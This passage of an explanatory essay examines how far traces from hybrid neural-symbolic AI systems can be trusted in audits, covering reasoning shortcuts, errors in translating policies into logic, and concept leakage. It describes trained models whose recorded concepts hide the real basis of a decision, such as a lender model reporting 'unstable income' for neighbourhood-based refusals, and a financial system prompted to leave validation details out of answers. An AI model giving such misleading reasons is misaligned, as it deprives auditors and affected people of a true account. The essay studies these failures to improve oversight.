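| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

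The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because ordinary training doesn't stop a network from giving two different digits the same meaning. Marconato and colleagues report that networks are often prone to merging concepts. An auditor should therefore use the column that allows sharing, unless the system's design rules out sharing.

The large shortcut counts for the shape and driving tasks come from only two to eight invented examples instead of the full training data, and Takemura and colleagues stopped counting at 10,000. More data can only reduce the number of shortcuts, so the full BDD-OIA dataset might allow far fewer.

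Each of these searches took about half a second or less. But Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known for the hardest cases. They also show that checking every pair of meanings for a possible swap can miss a shortcut. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but moving all three along by one place doesn't.

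Counting shortcuts shows only what could go wrong in training. To examine trained networks, developers can train several extractors on the same data and compare their concepts. If the data don't determine what "pedestrian" means, different networks may learn different meanings. BEARS, a 2024 method by Marconato and colleagues, encourages such differences during training and then averages the networks' predictions. Five to ten networks are usually enough.

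Suppose one network correctly outputs "pedestrian only" for an image and another outputs "red light only", both with certainty. Averaging their outputs gives each combination a probability of 0.5, a clear sign that the concepts are uncertain, but "stop" still has a probability of 1. A single extractor that treats the concepts as independent can't reproduce this. If it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, "neither" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "stop" drops to 0.75. Training pushes it towards certainty about one of the two combinations instead.

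*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal predictor as one that spreads its probability evenly over all the concepts that the data can't distinguish. In practice, according to Marconato and colleagues, hybrid systems tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts, so high probabilities in an ordinary trace don't show that the concepts are right. BEARS reduces this overconfidence, and the newer NeSyDM achieves similar or better results with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step.

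If the networks disagree about "pedestrian", the training data did not determine its meaning, although the network in the car may still have learned the right one. Agreement is weaker evidence because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Remedies and their costs

Labelling concepts for training is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. An extractor that can learn any mapping might get all the labelled combinations right and still be wrong about the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts produce more than two million combinations.

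Choosing carefully which labels to collect can considerably reduce the number needed. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four network outputs that stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, where the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy these rules. Labelling the first output leaves two, and labelling the second leaves one. With BEARS, developers can ask people to label the concepts on which the networks disagree most.

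The driving tasks were harder. Takemura and colleagues also tested a procedure that removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. On BDD-OIA it had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules had contributed almost nothing. On SDD-OIA it failed altogether. That is odd, since fixing all 21 outputs should leave no alternatives, and the cause may lie in how the team set up the task.

Extra rules can also separate concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red light and a green light can't appear together. If the training data include images of pedestrians in front of green lights, an extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break that rule. This takes little work if an expert can think of a suitable rule. But some tasks don't allow one, since adding a rule to arithmetic would change what addition means.

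Another option is to train the extractor on several tasks at once. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, further labels reduce the number of readings as follows:

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All three | 1 |

In these two examples, a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20, so the two tasks together don't leave only the correct reading, contrary to what Marconato and colleagues state. Telling 4 from 5 takes a task in which their order matters. A remaining symmetry like this one is easy to overlook, even in a task with four digits, so developers should check the combined tasks with a tool such as countrss.

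More varied examples of the same task can also work. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the original training set leaves only the correct reading, because the first new sum determines the 5, the 5 determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

Prototypes need very few labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the system picks the concept whose labelled examples have the most similar numbers. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) shows that this method greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if the images of each concept form a separate cluster. Images of handwritten digits probably do, but pedestrians vary much more and often appear next to traffic lights, so a few examples may not be enough to separate the two concepts.

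Some remedies require no additional labels. Developers can make the network redraw the image from its concepts, which discourages it from merging a 2 and a 5 because the merged concept wouldn't specify which digit to draw. This doesn't prevent the network from swapping the two concepts, since it can still redraw both digits correctly under each other's names. Redrawing a whole street scene is also very difficult. Other methods encourage the network to use all the concepts or to avoid extreme probabilities. Andolfi and Giunchiglia note that redrawing and encouraging the use of all the concepts both fail on the harder rsbench tasks.

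If the extractor has swapped its concepts, people can rename them after training. An auditor who finds that "red light" always means "pedestrian" and vice versa can correct the names, and every old trace becomes readable. Renaming doesn't work if the extractor has merged the concepts, because the trace no longer contains the information needed to separate them.

### When shortcuts don't matter

Supporters of hybrid systems can reply that a shortcut, by definition, leaves the labels correct and the rules intact. Marconato and colleagues agree that shortcuts are not a problem if the only goal is accurate, rule-compliant predictions. They describe an agent in a simple game that must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door. The order doesn't matter, so the agent can confuse the two objects and still play perfectly. A new task that requires only the gem would expose the mistake.

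The reply works if the rules stay the same, new cases resemble the training data, and nobody relies on the concepts themselves. The first two conditions are hard to guarantee for long. A city may introduce a rule for ambulances, and a car may meet combinations that its training data lacked, as in the experiment with digit sums. Developers may also add a concept such as "stop sign" to an extractor that already misidentifies red lights, and the network can then confuse stop signs with red lights. Proofs about the system that mention pedestrians depend on what the extractor actually labels "pedestrian".

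The third condition almost never holds in an audit that uses traces, least of all when the policy concerns the reasons for a decision, because the audit then relies on the concepts as evidence. Suppose a lender may refuse applicants with an unstable income or large debts, and it trains an extractor on past decisions. If some of those refusals were due to the applicant's neighbourhood, the extractor can fit them by reporting "unstable income" for people who live there. The system's refusals would match the past decisions and comply with the rule, and every trace would show a permitted reason. An auditor could discover the problem only by checking the applicants' actual incomes.

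## Formalisation, or whether the rules say what the policy says

An auditor who checks the applicants' incomes can find out whether the lender's concepts are right. The rules may still be wrong, because errors can arise in translating a written policy into logic. Researchers call this translation formalisation, and language models now do much of it. In systems like ATA, the insurance example, a solver then derives the decision. In others, the solver checks a chatbot's answer.

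### One refund claim, step by step

Suppose a shop's policy reads: "You can return an item for a refund within 30 days of delivery. This time limit does not apply to faulty items." Anna's kettle arrived on 2 March. On 10 April she writes that it has started to leak and asks whether she can have her money back. A correct run has four steps:

1. The language model translates the policy into the rule refund ⇔ (days ≤ 30 ∨ faulty), where "days" counts the days since delivery.
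2. It translates Anna's message into the facts days = 39 and faulty = yes.
3. It translates her question into a query: does "refund" follow?
4. The solver puts the facts into the rule. The first condition fails, since 39 is more than 30, but the second holds, so "refund" follows.

The solver does only the last step. Meaning can get lost in any of the other three:

| Where | Translation error | Outcome |
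|---|---|---|
| Rules | The model drops the second sentence of the policy and writes refund ⇔ days ≤ 30. | The solver derives "no refund". |
| Facts | The model doesn't connect "started to leak" with "faulty" and records faulty = no. | The solver derives "no refund". |
| Question | A chatbot has answered "Yes, and we'll pay the return postage", and the model translates only the part about the refund. | The solver confirms the refund, and nothing checks the promise about postage. |

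With the first error, the system concludes that no refund is due because a refund requires days ≤ 30 and days = 39. The logic is valid, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the original policy.

Even the correct version, like the stopping rule, settles a case that the policy leaves open, because its ⇔ rules out a refund for an intact kettle after 30 days. If the shop wants staff to be able to make exceptions, it might prefer a one-way rule ("if days ≤ 30 or faulty, then refund").

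### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers this design as a product called Automated Reasoning checks. Its announcement *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a language model's response is accurate. AWS added a claim of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated it in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

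The research behind the product appears in a paper by its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first splits a policy document into pieces, translates each piece into rules and merges the results. The customer's experts can then inspect, test and correct the rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the three translations and, by default, the system goes on only if all three agree. The solver then returns one of four main verdicts:

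- **Valid:** the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.
- **Invalid:** the conclusion contradicts them.
- **Satisfiable:** the conclusion could be true or false.
- **Impossible:** the premises themselves contradict the rules.

In one of their examples, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to visit a park in the low season. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, entry costs $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of value. Although using them reduces the senior discount to 25%, buying $15 worth of credits for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this option and returned "Satisfiable", while two language models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

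To test the system, An and colleagues used 563 questions with answers, of which 377 answers were right. They produced most of the other 186 by altering right answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. The system judged each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and it used rules that no person had vetted. It approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly. These counts yield very different scores depending on the measure:

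| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: decisions that are not wrong approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Share of bad answers that the system stopped | 548/558 | 98.2% |
| Precision: share of approved answers that were right | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that were correct | 717/1,689 | 42.4% |
| Recall: share of right answers that the system approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |

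The advertised "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" probably refers to soundness, the only one of these measures that reaches 99%. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4%, because the system did not approve 962 of the 1,131 correct answers (85%), which a buyer reading that claim would hardly expect.

The choice of measure also determines how many mistakes get through. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong:

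| What "99%" might mean | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|
| The checker catches 99% of the wrong answers. | 5 |
| The checker approves 9,000 answers, and 99% of those are right. | 90 |
| Wrong approvals make up 1% of all decisions (99% soundness). | 100 |

A checker that approved everything would let all 500 mistakes through and still have a soundness of 95%, or 99% if the chatbot made only 100 mistakes. A checker that rejected everything would always score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they report recall alongside it, but the advertised figure is given without recall.

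The system looks better than the advertisement suggests if the customer cares mainly about avoiding wrong approvals. At the rates in the test, it would approve about 1,420 right answers and nine wrong ones out of the 10,000, and hold back the remaining 8,571. An and colleagues argue that this is a sensible trade in finance or healthcare, since a language model can revise a rejected answer or a person can take over. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. That share counts the checker's own approvals, so it doesn't show how many of the newly approved answers were right.

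Requiring three matching translations reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced right ones from 317 to 169. Three language models that judged the answers without using logic approved 366 right answers and 30 wrong ones. All three translators work from the same set of rules, so comparing their translations can't detect an exception that the system dropped when it translated the policy.

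A "Valid" verdict also covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may call the claim valid. The "verifiable proof" therefore applies only to the translated part of the answer, checked against the translated policy.

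### Finance and student advising

Some systems described in similar terms don't use a solver to check anything. *VERAFI* ("Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence"; Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) used Amazon's tool to write more than 80 rules for questions about company accounts, such as "the current ratio equals current assets divided by current liabilities". It places these rules in a language model's prompt as guidance. The model can ignore or misapply them, and no later step would detect it.

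A second language model graded the answers and scored their factual correctness at 94.7%. Without the rules, the same system scored 90.4%. A simpler system that only retrieved documents and wrote an answer scored 52.4%, so most of the improvement came from other additions, including a calculator and web search. The 4.3-point gain from the rules may not mean much, because the test seems to have been small. Akinfaderin and Subramanian's hit rates for document retrieval are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had only about 21 questions, each worth about 4.8 points.

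VERAFI's prompt also instructs the model to leave rule numbers and validation details out of its answers so that they read like a professional report, but an auditor would want those details included. One sample rule defines return on assets using average total assets, while the system's description mentions only total assets. Analysts use both versions, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which one the system applied.

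For Aurora, a student advising system, Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) stored a university's course catalogue in a database and wrote the rules on prerequisites and credit limits in Prolog, a logic programming language. When a student asks what to take next, the database and the rules select the permitted courses, and a language model then writes the recommendation. Because people wrote the rules, no language model could lose an exception while translating the policy into Prolog. However, Lugones and colleagues list electives, double majors and institutional exceptions as future work, so the rules still omit some exceptions.

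The test of Aurora used 20 queries from invented students and compared its answers with those of two senior students who acted as advisors. The average similarity in meaning was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.68 for the language model alone. The courses Aurora recommended matched the reference answers with a precision and recall of 0.81 to 0.83. The language model alone scored close to zero on this measure, but it didn't have the course catalogue, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the rules from the benefit of having the catalogue.

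None of these scores measures compliance with the university's policy. A recommended course can differ from the reference answer and still be permitted, and two texts can be very similar in meaning even though one includes a course the student is not allowed to take.

### How often translations are well formed but wrong

A formalisation is well formed if a program accepts its syntax and faithful if it means the same as the original. Well-formedness is easy to test automatically but is a poor guide to faithfulness. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) collected 3,000 translations of long English sentences into logic, produced by three small language models. Of these, 1,712 were well formed, but only 692 were faithful.

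Stronger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted the translations by the paper's own system, GPT-5.2 with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models acting as judges found only 57.7% of the statements faithfully translated. Three experts reviewed all 67 rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 24% of all the statements had a translation that Lean accepted but that stated something else.

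Access to the error messages greatly increased the share of well-formed translations, but nearly half of that increase came from translations the judges rejected. A model that keeps revising until the errors disappear can change the statement. The same could happen to a company's policy rules if it lets a language model repair them until the solver reports no errors.

The GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83% of the translations by the latest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those by GPT-5.2 without tools. A closer review found translation errors in only four of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations, and most of the remaining rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, which calls for some caution, but Lean also proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent. Faithful translation of textbook mathematics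 may soon be normal. Policies are a different kind of text, and these results don't show how well the same models translate them.

### Ways to test a translation

One test is to translate the formula into English and back into logic, and to check whether the two formulas match. Because this never involves the original policy, it can miss errors in the formula. If the model has turned the shop's policy into refund ⇔ days ≤ 30, it can render this as "customers get a refund only within 30 days" and translate that sentence back into the same formula. In one of Clark and Katz's experiments, the test accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but caught only 22.0% of those with a deliberate error.

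Developers can also ask a language model whether the formula matches the original. The best small model that Clark and Katz tried as a judge accepted 98.8% of correct translations of long sentences, but also half of the wrong ones. Larger models are more reliable. Zhang and colleagues' pair of judges agreed with the majority of three experts on 54 of 59 translations from an outside system, and the experts confirmed 44 of the 46 that the judges accepted.

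Comparing several independent translations, as Amazon does, catches random errors. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses this approach for requirements about the order of events. Several generators each write a formula, the system searches for sequences of events on which the formulas differ, and the generators revise their formulas until they agree. Comparison works less well for errors the generators share, and Zhang and colleagues point out that different language models tend to make the same errors.

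Clark and Katz use no language model at this stage. Their program derives the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar, and a solver checks whether the translation is equivalent to any of them. The program made no mistakes on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them with a deliberate error. It abstains when the grammar can't handle a sentence. As a filter for three sets of reasoning problems, it let through between 25.5% and 70.2% of the questions, and all the resulting answers were right. Someone has to configure the program for each new field.

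The grammar sometimes permits readings that hardly anyone would choose. For sentences of the form "some customer is not eligible", the program accepted the translation "no customer is eligible". Other sentences have several natural readings. "Every order includes a discount code" could mean the same code for every order or a separate code for each. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading. A test that compares each translation with a single official answer will therefore reject some good translations.

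Expert review also has limits. Zhang and colleagues used three experts, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations, even though the statements came from mathematics, where meanings are unusually precise.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics is the strongest case for machine-checked reasoning. Lean's core, a small program that many people have examined, checks every step of a proof. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they retracted it because of an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would have rejected a proof with an invalid step like that.

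In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that runs a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete version of the proof in Lean. Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't certify that this statement is the conjecture Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had in mind.

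A small change to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows why this matters. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree d maps n yes-or-no inputs to a number between 0 and 1, and its output varies by at least a fixed amount, then some input has influence at least 1/poly(d) (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). An input's influence is roughly how much the output changes when that input flips, and poly(d) is a quantity that grows no faster than some fixed power of d.

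The difficulty is that the same formula for poly(d) has to work for all these polynomials. If a translator put the words in the wrong order and allowed a different formula for each polynomial, the statement would be trivial. Any polynomial whose output varies has an input with some influence, so one could choose a formula that gives a bound below that influence. Lean would accept a proof of this version too.

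To rule out such mistakes, people have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version of PSI's work and Jim Halverson checked the proof.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) documents similar misstatements. Its main example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One translation omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the theorem false. Another changes "there is a point at which the function is at least as large as at every other point" to "for every point, there is one at which the function is at least as large". This holds for any function, because the second point can be the same as the first. People will probably notice the error in the false version when nobody can prove it,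 but the trivial version is easy to prove, so the proof attempt doesn't reveal the mistake.

The English sentence doesn't mention the condition about empty sets either. Mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation is wrong and a faithful one has to add the condition. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 460 items around statements like this, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text and on unstated conventions.

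In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of an advanced system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning. Existing problem sets such as miniF2F can't detect such changes because they test how well a system proves formal statements that are assumed to be correct. Problem sets can also be faulty. *NeuroSTAR* removed 48.43% of the data in the sets it used because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

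*Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, treats a system as certified even if a language model does the translating, as long as the final output must pass a sound checker. It cites a score of 95.08% on miniF2F as evidence. Calling the system certified is reasonable if the word refers to the proof. But miniF2F supplies the formal statements, so the score doesn't show whether a system would have translated the original problems correctly.

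In mathematics, people can leave most of the checking to the machine. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models in November 2026 to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Nobody can read that much code, but people need to check only the statement and its definitions. With a company policy, people have to check the whole rulebook, even though the solver's derivation may be only three lines long. An and colleagues' system turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules.

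### Policies that are unclear, incomplete or out of date

A translation can be faithful only if the original has a definite meaning. Rombach and colleagues point out that regulations contain implicit preconditions and context-dependent terms, and that several sets of regulations often apply at once. They consider it an open problem to produce rules that are faithful to what regulators intended and that software can also enforce. *NeuroSTAR* reports a more basic obstacle with driving law. The main limitation was that the formal language had no symbols for some of what the law refers to.

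An and colleagues found ambiguities in the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. It states that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but not whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight anyway. It also doesn't specify what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. Writing a formal rule requires choosing an answer in each case. If a language model writes the rule, it makes a legal decision that nobody at the airline may have noticed, and that decision later appears in the trace as the policy.

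A rule can also become outdated when the policy behind it changes. Rombach and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date on which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect, which was right until the amendments of July 2026 postponed them. A rule based on the old date would have matched the Act in June but been wrong by August. Auditors therefore need to know which version of the policy each rule came from and whether that version was in force on the day of the decision.

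The best defence of written rules is that people can find and fix mistakes in them, which is very hard to do with the numbers inside a neural network. The Ryanair case supports this. The policy first rules out refunds for anyone who didn't take a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let on board. The language model translated both passages but didn't connect them, so one rule required a refund for these passengers and another forbade it. When a test question described such a passenger, the system returned "Impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules.

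People then spent several hours correcting the rules with the system's help. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of right answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the questions had bad answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be above 10%. The people correcting the rules had also seen some of the questions, although about a third were new.

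The conflict was detectable because the rule set contained both rules. If the language model had dropped the exception, as in the case of Anna's kettle, the general rule would have contradicted nothing. The system would have approved the answer "no refund" and cited the rule. To find an omission, a person has to compare the rules with the policy sentence by sentence or test them on cases with known answers. That is feasible for two sentences about refunds but much harder for 1,467 rules.

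Written rules help considerably once someone has found the omission. The shop can add the missing exception in one line and rerun all its old claims under the corrected rule. If it kept the customers' original messages, it can also find the people whose faulty kettles it refused to refund.

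## Explanation, or whether the recorded reasons are real and usable

The shop can find out which refunds it owed by rerunning old claims, but it has to rely on the reasons in its records to find out why it refused a particular refund. Those reasons are useful to an auditor only if they are faithful, meaning they report what actually produced the decision, and if a reader can spot a mistake in them.

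### Where a symbolic trace begins

If the rules compute the decision, as in DeepProbLog, the trace is faithful from the concepts onward. Marra and colleagues see this as an advantage of keeping the rules as a separate component instead of building them into the training loss. People can then check which symbols led to the decision and correct any that are wrong. But the trace doesn't show what the network responded to in the image. Finding that out takes other methods, such as identifying circuits inside the network, as Marra and colleagues suggest.

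The numbers behind the concepts can also carry information that has nothing to do with their names. Suppose some of the training videos show drivers braking for the car in front. The rules cover only pedestrians and red lights, so the extractor can get these labels right only by raising the probability of one or both. It might learn to output 0.4 for each whenever there are brake lights ahead:

P(stop) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

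The car stops because of the brake lights, but the trace shows two uncertain concepts and a cautious decision, as it might in fog. Both concepts' probabilities are below 0.5, so they count as correct "no" answers, and a test of concept accuracy would not reveal the problem. This is called concept leakage, which occurs when a concept's numerical value carries information that is not part of the concept's stated meaning.

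### Experiments on concept leakage

Most research on leakage uses concept bottleneck models, in which one network predicts named concepts and a second part predicts the label from them. The second part is usually learned, whereas most hybrid systems use written rules instead. Written rules leave less room for exploiting small differences between probabilities, so leakage may well be weaker in hybrid systems.

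In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. If those probabilities had carried information only about the two concepts, the second network should have done no better than guessing, at 50%, but it reached 69%.

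The extra accuracy came from small differences between the probabilities. The first network's output for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits, so a digit that looks a bit like a 4 gets a slightly higher value. The second network learned to use these differences. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so leakage can occur even if nothing rewards a network for storing the extra information.

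In another experiment, the label depended on three concepts, but the model had only two of them. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concepts and the label together, the score rose to 0.999 because the model had encoded the missing concept in the probabilities of the other two. The car with the brake lights has the same problem, since its rules also lack a concept that the labels depend on.

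Rounding concepts to yes or no removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label, and rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50%. Designs that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the rules, such as abductive learning, should therefore be less prone to leakage. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the images than one would expect, so these designs can still leak.

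Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so it is hard to notice. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict the label "male". Someone reading the explanation would conclude that the model used age.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. They call this concepts-task leakage (CTL):

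CTL = I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y), or 0 if the result is negative

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ the predicted probability and y the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much learning the concept's value reduces that uncertainty.

Suppose half the images have the label "stop", and half of those contain a pedestrian. Knowing whether there is a pedestrian removes about 31% of the uncertainty about the label. The extractor outputs 0.9 if there is a pedestrian, 0.4 if the driver stopped for another reason and 0.1 if the driver didn't stop. These outputs fully determine the label, so the CTL is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, even though rounding them correctly shows whether each image contains a pedestrian. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same idea to pairs of concepts.

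*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four kinds of concept-based model, from one training run each:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concepts as lists of numbers (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The ECBM appears to leak the least by far, but only because it doesn't use its concepts to decide. It predicts the label directly from the image, so the concepts don't need to carry hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such routes around the concepts as leakage too. A low CTL score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if someone has also shown that nothing bypasses the concepts.

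*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without information theory. Researchers retrain the model after giving each image the concept labels of another image chosen at random. These concept labels are useless for predicting the image's final label, so any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model that gets its concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

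Leakage scores are estimates, and their stability can depend on the classifier used to compute them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found this with their own measure. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where researchers know how much information should leak.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Leakage also limits what people can do with a trace because it reduces their ability to intervene, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. This suggests a direct test in which a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value and checks whether the decision changes as the rule requires. Over many cases, these corrections should improve the decisions, or at least not make them worse.

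Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate. The last column shows how far label accuracy fell short, after they had corrected every concept, of what a decision component trained on the true concepts achieved:

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | A | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
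| Table of numbers | B | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Images of 3D shapes | A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Images of 3D shapes | B | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both models scored perfectly on the usual measures for the 3D shapes, but model B got only about a third of the labels right when given the true concepts, because its decisions had relied on the exact probabilities.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly delete that information, which could be dangerous.

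The test works differently for different hybrid designs:

- **DeepProbLog** computes the label from the concepts, so a corrected concept always has the effect that the rule requires. The change in accuracy over many images is more informative. For the car that stops at brake lights, correcting both concepts to 0 turns each of those stops into "go", and label accuracy falls. The cause could be leakage, an incomplete rule or both.
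- **The semantic loss** doesn't make the label depend on the concepts, so changing "red light: yes" to "no" in the network's output has no effect on the decision. This exposes the bypass immediately.

According to Parisini and colleagues, a model that responds poorly to corrected concepts has leakage, but a model that responds well may have it too. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a list of numbers, and its training includes corrected concepts. CEMs can respond well to corrections and still leak more than other models. On a dataset of bird photographs, their accuracy stayed essentially the same when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so the named concepts can't have mattered much.

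Wrongly grounded concepts can pass as well. If the car has swapped pedestrians and red lights, correcting both concepts still leads to "stop".

An incomplete set of concepts is a common cause of leakage, and developers can check for it before they train anything. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete sets in 14 of 15 comparisons. They recommend first checking how well the true concepts predict the label. For the car, developers could apply the stopping rule to a few hundred images with hand-labelled concepts. If the rule fails to predict many of the stops, it lacks information it needs, and the extractor may learn to pass that information through the concepts.

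### Finding the part of the input that was enough

Formal explanations address the step from the image to the concepts. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, work backwards from the decision:

1. They look for a minimal set of concepts that is enough, together with the rules, to force the decision.
2. For each of these concepts, they look for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to force the network's reading of it.

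"Minimal" means that removing any item would break the guarantee. One decision can have several minimal sets, and the method doesn't always find the one with the fewest pixels.

In one of their examples, the system must decide whether the handwritten binary number 000 is greater than 101. The first digits are enough to decide this, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is always smaller than one that starts with 1. The method therefore ignores the images of the other four digits and explains only why the network read the first digits as 0 and 1.

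Paul and colleagues tested the method on comparisons like this, on patterns in strings of digits, and on finding the shortest path through a small Pac-Man maze. They compared it with SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to an output:

| Method | Average share of pixels, all tasks | Average time, Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, guarantee for all images | 16% | 8 minutes |
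| Two steps, guarantee for similar images only | 9% | 10 minutes |
| Two steps, with SHAP for the pixels | 18% | 1 second |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid system | 7% | almost 21 hours |
| SHAP on a purely neural system | 60% | 5 minutes |

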